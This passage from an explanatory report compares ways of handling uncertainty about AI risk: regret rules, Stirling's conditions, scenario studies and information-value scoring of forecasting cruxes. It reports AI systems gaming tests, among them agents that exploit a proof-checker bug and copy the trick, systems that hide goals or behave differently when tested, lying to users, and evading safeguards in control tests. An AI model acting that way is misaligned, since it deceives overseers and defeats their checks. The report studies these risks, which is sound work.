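The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result in the same column. Releasing now has a regret of 0 if the system is aligned and 45 if it is misaligned, while testing first has regrets of 3 and 0. A developer who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will test first, and can decide this without estimating the probability of misalignment. A developer who aims for the best possible result will release now.

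The regret rule doesn't require probabilities, but it does require agreement on how good or bad each outcome is. If a second developer rates the harm from releasing a misaligned system at −7 instead of −50, the largest regret from releasing falls to 2, compared with 3 for testing, so that developer would choose release under the same rule. Better probabilities would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how bad the outcome is. This kind of disagreement is called ambiguity, and it can persist even after the outcome has occurred.

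Multicriteria mapping is Stirling's main example of a method for ambiguity. Participants score each option on several criteria and weight the criteria, and the analyst shows how the ranking differs between participants. In 1999 Stirling and his colleagues used it with leading British science advisers to study genetically modified crops. Civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use", but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, liked having the alternatives laid out. Stirling is describing his own method, but his account does suggest that politicians can cope with more than one answer.

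Ignorance is harder still to deal with. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer seemed inert and harmless, and assessors could not have estimated the probability of the damage because they had not thought of the mechanism. Stirling's advice, which is close to Collingridge's, is to prefer reversible choices and to support several approaches so that one surprise does not undermine them all.

Stirling's risk corresponds roughly to statistical uncertainty in the matrix, his "uncertainty" to scenario uncertainty, and his ignorance to the deeper levels. Ambiguity has no level of its own in the matrix and appears mostly in the context. Stirling warns that the four conditions usually occur together, so an assessor should expect several of them in one problem.

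Some statisticians reject the distinction between uncertainty and risk. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* (Stirling, Hayes and Delborne, 2018), a paper on synthetic biology, describes their objection. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they can always state one, and they regard this as the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain results. The reply is that sometimes neither past evidence nor the available models support any particular number, and stating one anyway implies knowledge that nobody has.

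As Bayesians point out, anyone who acts is in effect betting on some probability. But suppose two careful people study the same evidence about AI in 2030, and one gives an outcome a 2 percent chance while the other gives it 40 percent. Averaging their answers to 21 percent would hide why they differ, which is the most useful thing to learn from them.

### Exact error bars on a doubtful model

An error bar normally shows how far off a result could be if the model behind it is right. *Controversy and consensus* (Woods-Robinson, Abeynayaka and colleagues, 2025) discusses what happens when the model may be wrong in life cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. When a technology exists only in a laboratory, analysts have to guess what the factory will look like and what people will use the product for. The group polled people at conferences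 on whether such assessments need sophisticated uncertainty analysis, and the answers split almost evenly, so the paper sets out both sides.

Supporters of methods such as Monte Carlo simulation say that a single figure suggests more certainty than anyone has. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer runs the model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from probability distributions. The spread of the results is usually more realistic than a range calculated by setting every input to its best value and then to its worst.

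Opponents reply that the data gaps that make the result uncertain also leave analysts without evidence for choosing the distributions. Such a simulation varies the model's parameters but typically not its structure, which is often the larger source of uncertainty for a new technology. For example, the first life cycle assessments of quantum computers underestimated the machines' environmental effects because they left out error correction and the equipment for extreme cooling. Varying the parameters could not have revealed these omissions.

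The opponents' argument is stronger for very early technologies, where it makes more sense to set rough upper and lower bounds, or to work out what would have to be true for the new technology to beat the old one. Both sides agree that assessors should focus on which factors affect the result most rather than on its exact value.

Energy research shows how misleading narrow ranges can be. Stirling compared 63 peer-reviewed studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny ranges or none, yet their results differed by several orders of magnitude. Taken together, they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study would have seen a precise answer without learning how much it depended on the researchers' assumptions.

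The same problem can arise when developers test an AI system. Suppose it behaves well in all of 3,000 trials. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 0.1 percent. But the rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which people will use the system. If the system can recognise a test and behaves differently in real use, the true failure rate could be much higher. Passing 30,000 such trials would lower the bound to 0.01 percent, but it would not show whether the system behaves the same way in real use.

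### One claim about 2030, link by link

An assessment might claim that by 2030 a widely deployed AI system will act against its developers' intentions and cause severe harm. The first uncertainty is in the context, because the claim can mean several things. It is unclear whether a system counts as widely deployed if its developer's staff use it for most of the company's research but nobody else uses it. "Severe" could mean a billion dollars of damage or a hundred deaths. Two assessors who expect the same events could therefore disagree about whether the claim will come true.

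Once they have agreed on a meaning, they can split the claim into a causal chain. Training rewards unintended behaviour (T), the system learns a lasting disposition from it (D), and the system is capable enough to do severe harm (C). People deploy it widely (W), safeguards fail (S), and severe harm follows (H). The probability of the whole chain is

P(chain) = P(T) × P(D | T) × P(C | T, D) × P(W | T, D, C) × P(S | T, D, C, W) × P(H | T, D, C, W, S)

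where the vertical bar means "given that". The table below is one reasonable way to classify the main uncertainty at each link.

| Link | Place in the Walker matrix | Stirling's condition | Could research settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | System data; statistical; lack of knowledge | Risk | Largely |
| Learned dispositions | Model structure; recognised ignorance; lack of knowledge | Ignorance | Partly |
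| Capability | Driving forces; scenario; both natures | Uncertainty | For today's systems, mostly |
| Deployment | Driving forces; scenario; mainly variability | Uncertainty | No, but people can control it |
| Safeguards | Structure and parameters; statistical to recognised ignorance; mainly lack of knowledge | Risk for familiar failures, ignorance for new ones | Partly |
| Harm | Context and outcomes; scenario; both natures | Ambiguity and uncertainty | Its size partly, its value no |

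Research could settle most of the uncertainty about training. A developer can have people examine a sample of the rewarded attempts and count how many involved cheating, such as rewriting tests. This needs no new science, though it will miss any cheating that the reviewers fail to recognise.

It is much harder to find out what the system has learned. A system that earned rewards by rewriting tests might do this only in programming, or it might try to get high scores by any means in every situation. It might also have learned something nobody has thought of, so the link belongs under ignorance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) explains why ordinary evidence is not enough here. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, which takes only one success, but alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even in situations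 they did not test.

Aircraft designers face a similar task and aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie offers this only as an analogy, because alignment researchers have no accident record to calculate such a figure from. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone. Still, if independent checks are as rare as this suggests, even good research will leave the link more uncertain than it has to be.

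Testing can show much of what existing systems can do, although testers may miss abilities, as they did with addition. For the systems of 2030, assessors have to rely on scenarios. Deployment depends on what companies, governments and users decide. Surveys can show how people use AI today, but Walker and colleagues' distinction between controllable and uncontrollable inputs is more useful here. If a government can ban AI systems from running a power grid unsupervised, it doesn't need to forecast whether companies would allow it.

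Researchers can test safeguards by having one AI system attempt forbidden actions while other systems and people try to catch it, then measuring how often it gets past them. This provides good evidence about the tactics tested, but weaker evidence about those a more capable system might use. Research can also estimate how far a failure would spread and how much harm it would do, but people will still have to decide how much of that they would accept.

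Small changes in the links' probabilities make a large difference to the final figure. If each of the six links has a probability of 50 percent, the chain has a probability of 1.6 percent. At 80 percent each, it has 26 percent. The links also depend on one another, which was Norton and colleagues' point about interactions. If a system has a 50 percent chance of being highly capable, and safeguards fail 60 percent of the time against highly capable systems but 10 percent of the time against others, the average failure rate is 35 percent. An assessor who multiplies 50 percent by that average gets a 17.5 percent chance that the system is highly capable and gets past the safeguards, but the correct figure is 30 percent. A chain also covers only one route to harm, so its probability is a lower bound for the whole claim.

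### Capability-led and adoption-led views

People who disagree about AI often place the main uncertainty at different stages. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, look mostly at deployment and what follows it. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Assessors should then ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe.

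Two of the three had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they expected transformative effects to take decades. They distinguished between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argued that each has its own speed limit.

Others worry more about capability and learned dispositions. Prospect quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, on cases where AI systems appeared to lie to their users even though neither their instructions nor their training was meant to make them do so. Navaie raises the possibility that an advanced system could hide unsafe behaviour during tests, so that a pass might itself be a sign of deception. If that happens, the later links offer much less protection, because companies will deploy a system that seems safe but has information it can use to get around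 the safeguards.

The adoption-led and capability-led views differ mainly on how strongly the later links depend on the earlier ones. On the adoption-led view, organisations, laws and professional habits hold back even very capable AI, whereas on the capability-led view a sufficiently capable system gets around them. In the Walker matrix, this is a disagreement about model structure, so more precise estimates for each link will not resolve it. Experiments on whether safeguards fail more often as systems become more capable would provide direct evidence.

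The evidence so far is mixed. Conversational AI has spread fast, though asking a chatbot for advice is very different from letting it run a hospital. Anthropic's use of its own systems to speed up its research challenges the adoption-led view more seriously, because a company can deploy AI internally without waiting for anyone else. But Epoch's tests of AI on its staff's work point to slower change. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote for open-ended research tasks, and see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on those with easily checked answers.

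### Resilience as an alternative to prediction

Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences, with alignment as only one part and resilience at the centre. Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and trains its staff to work without computers can get through an AI failure, a cyberattack or a power cut, and nobody has to predict which will happen. Resilience therefore suits Stirling's condition of ignorance, where prediction is least reliable.

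Walker and colleagues similarly advise decision makers to try to reduce the damage from surprises and not expect to eliminate surprises altogether. They borrow a comparison between Captain Cook, who could plan his voyage around the world years in advance, and Lewis and Clark, who set out across the unexplored American West knowing they would have to choose between routes but not where or when.

Resilience still requires some prediction, since a government with a limited budget has to choose between, for example, stocks of medicine and spare parts for the power grid. It also works only if recovery is possible. Navaie notes that many of the harms that concern alignment researchers would be irreversible, and offline records are no help if nobody is left to restore them. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence, but they have an interest in the claim because their article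 announces a new organisation that will work on it. A hospital's backups are still worth having on either view of AI. The two views differ more on how much money should go to alignment, because the capability-led view expects more of the harm to be irreversible.

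## How do scenario and pathway studies pick out the most important uncertainties?

The adoption-led and capability-led views each put one uncertainty first, whereas scenario studies try to consider several at once. A scenario is a story about how the future could turn out under stated assumptions, and a good set of scenarios covers a wide range of plausible futures without predicting which will happen. Scenarios are useful when analysts have no probabilities to work with, which Walker and colleagues call scenario uncertainty. Readers lose track if more than a few factors vary between the stories, so scenario writers have to be selective. They usually look for critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both highly important to the outcome and highly uncertain.

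### The British scenarios of 2023

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) shows the method step by step. The British government's science advisers wrote the scenarios quickly in 2023 for the Bletchley Park summit, with contributions from over 70 experts from universities, industry and government.

The team first set aside what seemed fairly certain. Leading models would keep improving for a few years, and a few companies would stay at or near the front, so every scenario includes these trends. The team then used desk research and workshops to identify 27 uncertainties, from shortages of computing power to public sentiment, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: what AI can do, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

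For each of the five factors, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On access, for example, either big technology companies keep the best models behind their own services, or many smaller developers build and run open ones. This gave 32 possible combinations. The team called the two-outcome approach an "unrealistically binary simplification" but needed it to keep the number manageable. A consistency check cut these to 13, and the experts then voted to help choose the final five scenarios. They were looking for a diverse and interesting set, so likelihood played little part in the choice. The writers put the detail back only after the vote, scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor and giving it a full story.

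### How the consistency check works

The consistency check comes from morphological analysis, which lists the possible states of every factor and removes the combinations whose parts don't fit together. Testing pairs of states saves work, because if two states cannot occur together, every combination that contains both can be removed. With five factors that each have two possible states, ruling out one pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations.

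For example, the British experts thought that very capable AI fitted best with controlled access, because only big companies could afford the data and computing power. They also expected it to come with less cooperation between countries and less safety, since safety work tends to lag behind capability.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the same method for its own scenarios and published some of its rules, which make a clearer example. Three of its factors are:

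- automated research: AI can make AI research at least three times as fast;
- rivalry: the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to outpace each other;
- scalable alignment: someone knows a method that keeps AI systems aligned even when people can no longer judge their work.

Three yes-or-no factors give eight combinations, and two of the Centre's rules remove three of them.

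| Automated research | Rivalry | Scalable alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| Yes | No | Yes | Kept |
| Yes | No | No | Kept |
| No | No | Yes | Kept |
| No | Yes | Yes | Dropped: an arms race is unrealistic without automated research |
| No | Yes | No | Dropped under both rules |
| No | No | No | Dropped: unsolved alignment matters less without automated research |

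The rule about rivalry reflects the Centre's judgement that governments would not treat AI as a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research would bring. That is debatable, since governments have raced to build weapons that could not improve themselves.

The Centre also excluded some consistent combinations, based on which problems it thought deserved attention. Its rule about alignment drops worlds with no automated research, no all-out rivalry and no solution to alignment, because the Centre considered alignment a less critical concern there. Such a world is possible, and it is a fair description of early 2025, when the Centre was finishing its work. The Centre also left out a future in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy.

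Some conflicts appear only when three factors are considered together. The Centre reasoned that one developer cannot be a year ahead of everyone else while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, unless countries have agreed to coordinate development. This rule also excludes futures in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead, even though, on a literal reading of the definitions, both conditions would then hold without any agreement.

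### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 the team published a new set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It had reviewed the five critical uncertainties and decided that they still covered the main questions. The largest change was to separate labour displacement (whether AI replaces workers or complements them) from how widely people use AI, which made six factors. The team also replaced "safety" with "security" and gave each factor a new five-point scale whose ends mark the plausible range for 2030. It gave no probabilities for its five scenarios because it had placed likelihood outside the project's scope.

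| 2026 scenario | The world in 2030 | Closest 2023 scenario | Main changes in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed, and people give AI little autonomy | AI Disappoints | Use from 2 to 1 |
| Open Frontier | Progress has slowed, open models have nearly caught up, and misuse is widespread | AI "Wild West" | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, but humans still supervise it and many new jobs appear | None | New scenario |
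| Transformation Economy | AI is about as capable, but displaces a large share of cognitive workers | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Use from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems control critical infrastructure | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |

These changes reveal several weaknesses in the first set. In 2023 the team described a workforce in upheaval but gave AI use a middling score of 3. It has since raised the score to 5, because AI could hardly displace so many workers unless most firms adopted it. The consistency check could not have caught this, because it only compares different factors, and jobs and use belonged to the same one.

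The biggest score change is in safety. Knife's Edge scored 4 out of 5, even though it described a system too general for anyone to evaluate in all its applications. Its successor scores 1, partly because the team merged it with Unpredictable Advanced AI, a scenario that already scored 1. The right score depends on whether a system is aligned or only appears to be, so neither a high nor a low score suits a future in which nobody can tell. Alignment researchers worry most about that situation.

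The range of capability also moved up. At the low end of the 2023 range, AI in 2030 would still only respond to requests, with a human overseeing it. Experts had considered this plausible, but by 2026 it no longer was, because AI agents were already working for hours on their own. A 1 on the new scale means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. At the high end, the 2023 team treated a system better than all humans at all tasks as a "wildcard", possible but unlikely by 2030. Take-Off, now one of the five main scenarios, describes AI close to that level.

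The first set of scenarios was also gloomy by design. The team left out any new British policy so that it could test new policies against the scenarios, and most of the experts thought a good outcome would require new policy. In 2026 the team added another scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture.

The five broad factors held up well, but they were fairly safe choices, since few people would deny that AI's future depends on what it can do and how much people use it. The scores are also less precise than they look. In Slow Burn, for instance, access scores 2 in the comparison with the old set and 3 in the scenario itself.

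### What the new set leaves out

The Government Office for Science lists several limits of the new set. It has no separate factor for social effects such as loneliness and inequality. Shortages of data, energy or computing power could hold AI back in many futures, including some where the scenarios assume they don't. Public trust might be among the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust led the government to intervene, but the scenarios exclude intervention by the British government.

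The most important limit is the assumption that more capable AI will generally be used more. The team admits that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could keep adoption low even if AI became very capable, which is close to what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect. The 2023 set included such a scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. After the merger, no scenario combines very capable AI with little use, so a civil servant who tests a policy against all five won't test it against a strong version of the adoption-led view.

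A single security score cannot show which kind of research would help most in a given scenario, because it covers both whether AI systems act as intended and whether criminals can exploit them. Open Frontier does badly on security mainly because of misuse, and Take-Off because AI systems have acquired hidden goals during training. Better cyber defences would help a great deal in Open Frontier, but they would do much less about a system that is concealing its goals from its developer.

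### Nine factors behind two axes

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, ranging from a plateau to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors lead it.

The axes are a guide for readers, but the team at the Centre for Future Generations started from a list of 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another, leaving out those that were mainly causes or consequences of the others. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations, which the team filtered and grouped into about ten storylines.

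The Centre considered job loss mostly a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes, so it left it out of the final nine. The British team made job loss one of its six critical uncertainties. Both choices are reasonable, because someone studying what drives AI development can treat unemployment as a result, while a government that may have to support the unemployed needs to plan for it directly.

The reviewers shaped these scenarios too. The Centre invited 20 experts from academia, civil society and government to review them, and excluded people with direct ties to industry to avoid commercial influence. This also excluded the people who knew most about unreleased models. Several reviewers came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. In the first draft, an AI arms race led to open conflict, but some reviewers suggested a long standoff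 as an alternative, so the published version includes both endings.

Like the British team, the Centre considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it. It wanted readers to take every scenario seriously, and a low likelihood might have led them to skip one.

### An early attempt to score the conditions

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used a survey to collect numerical ratings of how AI might develop. The survey divided AI's future into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of the transition to advanced AI and the degree of international rivalry, with 47 possible conditions in all. Forty-two people rated the conditions' impact and 79 rated their likelihood.

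A sudden leap in capability, or "fast takeoff", had the highest impact score, 0.88 out of 1, but a likelihood of only 0.45. An arms race scored 0.86 for impact and 0.67 for likelihood, and AI that seeks influence scored 0.84 and 0.65. Respondents rated the likelihood of advanced general AI arriving in under 20 years at 0.42, in 20 to 40 years at 0.66, and in more than 40 years at 0.43.

These last three figures add up to 1.51. Probabilities for periods that don't overlap can't add up to more than 1, so the figures are better read as ratings of how plausible each period seemed. Their order also looks less credible now, because four years later the British government was planning for a scenario in which AI outperforms experts from 2029.

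Kilian and colleagues then combined the conditions in pairs by averaging their scores. Human-level general AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. But even if the ratings are treated as probabilities, the pair's likelihood cannot exceed 0.51, the likelihood of its less likely condition. If the two were independent, it would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. Averaging also ignores how conditions affect one another, which is the main reason for combining them. The researchers set the number of groups at four, used a computer program to sort 1,120 pairs into them, and wrote a scenario for each group.

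The researchers recruited some respondents through online alignment forums and conferences on existential risk, where people are more likely than most to worry about influence-seeking AI. They also reported that many experts found impact hard to judge and that ratings from the least experienced respondents varied widely.

Better ratings would still not have identified the critical uncertainties. An uncertainty is worth researching when the answer matters and people don't yet know it, but a likelihood score alone doesn't measure how much people disagree. If everyone agreed that an arms race was almost certain and very harmful, it would score near the top on both scales, even though there would be little left to learn about whether it was coming.

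### From bottlenecks to research questions

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ask how AI might get from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence (ASI). They define AGI as roughly the level of a typical person on most cognitive tasks, whereas ASI would outperform large organisations of experts at virtually everything.

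The studies describe four pathways to more capable AI, which could operate together. Developers could keep scaling up computing power, models and data, or discover a new kind of algorithm. Large groups of AI systems could achieve together what none could alone. AI could also speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. Only scaling has a long enough record for forecasters to fit a trend.

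The paper then lists seven bottlenecks that could slow progress, suggests what might overcome each, and turns them into a research agenda. The table summarizes five of the bottlenecks. The other two are a shortage of money, energy or materials, and the possibility that today's neural networks are the wrong technology.

| Possible bottleneck | What might overcome it | Question for research |
|---|---|---|
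| Training data run out | Simulations and data generated by AI | Do generated data improve new models enough? |
| Research gets harder as the field matures | AI researchers | How much must AI help to keep progress steady? |
| AI cannot go beyond the human concepts it learned | Groups of AI systems, or learning from raw data | Does training on human data limit what AI can discover? |
| Nobody can measure or reward superhuman ability | AI that helps to build tests | What test of general ability works above the human level? |
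| Governments or the public slow AI down | Competition between companies and countries | How could a slowdown work in practice? |

The second row shows how a general worry can become something to measure. According to research that Genewein and colleagues cite, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. AI research may become harder in the same way. But each year, hardware gets about 1.5 times better for the money, investment grows 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. At that rate, developers could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. The paper concludes that the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle, provided that AI can do a researcher's job and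 slow experiments don't hold it up.

Genewein and colleagues assume throughout that alignment "will be" solved well enough. They say this is "by no means a given" and assume it so they can concentrate on technical progress. This is a legitimate way to limit the paper's scope, but it also affects the conclusions about progress. If a developer can't trust its automated researchers, having 18 times as many of them is much less useful, because someone has to check their work. They acknowledge that unsafe systems would be hard to use for automated research, yet they do not include alignment among their seven bottlenecks.

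One of their examples shows how difficult it is to separate the subjects. In an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they could not stop the cheating. Measurement failed because the automatic checker accepted worthless proofs, and alignment failed because the agents pursued a passing result instead of what the researchers wanted.

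### How far scenarios can guide a choice

The four teams gave alignment very different places in their studies.

| Study | Whose judgement shaped it | Place of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science (2026) | Experts from government, universities and industry | Part of a factor that also covers misuse |
| Centre for Future Generations | Its own staff and 20 reviewers without direct industry ties | A separate factor, critical only once AI automates research |
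| Kilian and colleagues | Survey respondents, some of them from alignment forums | Several conditions, some with very high scores |
| Genewein and colleagues | Researchers, mostly at an AI developer | Assumed to be solved |

Four studies can't prove that people's backgrounds caused these differences, and each team had practical reasons for its design. But someone who read only one could conclude that alignment was the main problem, or hardly a problem at all. An assessor should compare several sets of scenarios, preferably by people with different interests, and look for factors that one team treats as central and another leaves out.

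Scenarios are most useful for testing policies. Suppose a government plans to require the leading AI companies to have their models tested before release. In the Transformation Economy scenario, a few companies dominate, so the rule would cover most of the AI that people use. In Open Frontier, many businesses run open models from all over the world, so the rule would miss much of the AI in use. The government can see from this that it also needs stronger cyber defences, even if it doesn't know how likely either scenario is. The 2023 team also looked for measures that would help in every scenario and found three: reducing bias, teaching AI skills and working with other countries. These are sensible, but almost anyone could have thought of them without scenarios.

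Scenarios are much harder to use for deciding which uncertainty deserves the most research. The authors chose them for variety, so two bad outcomes among five scenarios don't mean a 40 percent chance of a bad outcome. Scenarios also tend to change many things at once. AI is about equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but the two differ in adoption, access, cooperation and the effect on jobs. A reader can't tell which difference makes one future so much better than the other.

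The paired endings in the Centre for Future Generations scenarios come closer to isolating a single factor. Both endings of the plateau scenario share the same history until 2027, when a leading company finishes a very large training run. If the new system disappoints, investment collapses, but cheap and useful AI spreads and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards and use it for a wave of attacks. This contrast suggests that the result of one training run could matter a great deal. But the writers decided what would follow from each result, so the size of the difference depends on how they believe companies, investors and hackers would react.

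## How can one measure which uncertainty is most worth resolving?

Scenario writers use their own judgement to decide which factors to vary and what follows from each. Some forecasters have tried to replace part of that judgement with a calculation. They ask people how likely a final outcome is, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, and how each possible answer to a question that will be resolved sooner would change their estimate. They call the earlier question a crux if its answer would change the estimate substantially. The calculation gives each crux a score, so an assessor can compare questions about pathogens, company revenue and alignment on one scale. The method requires a probability for everything, including matters where Stirling would say that no evidence supports one.

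### How information value works

The Forecasting Research Institute has used the calculation to look for questions about AI. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conditional Trees* that it starts with three estimates from one person: P(U), the current probability of the final outcome U; P(c), the probability that the answer to the crux c is yes; and P(U | c), the probability of U if the answer is yes. These three determine the probability of U if the answer is no, because the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to P(U).

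The information value of the crux is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new set of probabilities is from an old one. Suppose a forecaster has been saying 10 percent and then learns something that makes 30 percent the right figure. The divergence is the price of sticking with 10 percent. It is the number of points the forecaster would lose on average, under a rule that scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no outcome with new probability q and old probability p,

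D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The divergence is zero if the answer doesn't change the forecast, and doubling the size of a shift more than doubles the divergence. The unit is the bit when the logarithms are base 2.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, proved that there is no decision for which an ordinary measure of distance, such as the simpler count of how many percentage points a forecast moves, matches the usefulness of information. The Kullback-Leibler divergence does match it for at least one kind of decision, such as a forecaster's choice of which probability to announce under the logarithmic rule. A government or a developer usually faces a different decision, so a question's score may not match its usefulness to them.

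The last step is to divide by the entropy of U, which measures how uncertain the person was to begin with:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

Entropy is highest when P(U) is one half and falls to zero when the person is sure either way. It is also the highest information value any question could have, because a question that settled U would remove all of the uncertainty. Dividing a question's information value by entropy gives the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to resolve. Without this step, someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand would give almost every question a tiny score because they have so little uncertainty to resolve.

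### Why a dramatic event can score lower

A hypothetical forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. The first of two invented cruxes, the audit question, is whether auditors will find by 2030 that a leading AI system hid its abilities during safety tests. The second, the power-grid question, is whether an AI system will seize control of a country's electricity grid by 2030.

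| | Audit question | Power-grid question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Risk of catastrophe if yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Risk of catastrophe if no | 0.05 | 0.092 |
| Divergence if yes, in bits | 0.222 | 2.536 |
| Divergence if no, in bits | 0.024 | 0.0005 |
| Information value, in bits | 0.0636 | 0.0259 |
| Share of the maximum | 13.6% | 5.5% |

For the audit question, the expected divergence is 0.20 × 0.222 + 0.80 × 0.024 = 0.0636 bits, and dividing by 0.469 gives a score of 13.6 percent. A seized power grid would be far more alarming than a bad audit, and its divergence is more than ten times as large, but the forecaster gives it only a 1 percent chance. In the other 99 percent of cases, the estimate falls only from 10 percent to 9.2 percent, so the forecaster learns almost nothing by waiting until 2030. The audit question is informative either way, since even a clean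 result would halve the estimated risk. That possibility accounts for nearly a third of the question's score.

However, a small change in the forecast can reverse this comparison. If the forecaster put the chance of a seized power grid at 2.5 percent instead of 1 percent, that question would score about 14 percent and move slightly ahead. Few people can tell a 1 percent chance from a 2.5 percent chance, so a ranking that depends on the difference is unreliable.

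An informative answer can also leave the forecaster less certain than before. If the auditors find a deceptive system, the estimate rises from 10 to 30 percent, which is closer to even odds, so the entropy rises from 0.469 to 0.881 bits. If they find nothing, the entropy falls to 0.286 bits. The average is 0.405 bits, and the drop from 0.469 to this average is the information value. The divergence equals the fall in entropy only on average, not for a single answer, as McCaslin and colleagues state in a footnote. Walker and colleagues warned that research sometimes increases uncertainty, and this measure allows for that.

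### Twenty-four interviews and 75 questions

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviews with experts would produce better questions than the ones people already discuss. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they worked with 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The outcome of interest was AI-caused human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

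Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked for the person's estimate of the risk. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by a given year, often 2030, and would greatly raise that estimate. The interviewee chose the best one and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They repeated this for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how the risk changes after an event. Most people learned the method in about ten minutes. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the best questions.

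A team of writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. For example, they turned "AI locks people out of control of their own lives" into a list of thresholds, such as AI systems keeping at least 5 percent of a democracy's adults from voting. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick judgements, along with rankings by colleagues who stood in for worried experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts, all worried about AI, answered a few questions each.

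For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily have arisen by chance (p = .10). The least informative popular questions were about AI-made films and chess.

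The table gives average scores, as a share of the maximum, for the five questions that the superforecasters rated highest and the two that the experts rated highest.

| Question | Due by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
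| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| A developer has to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Specialists think extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be affordable | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay it little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

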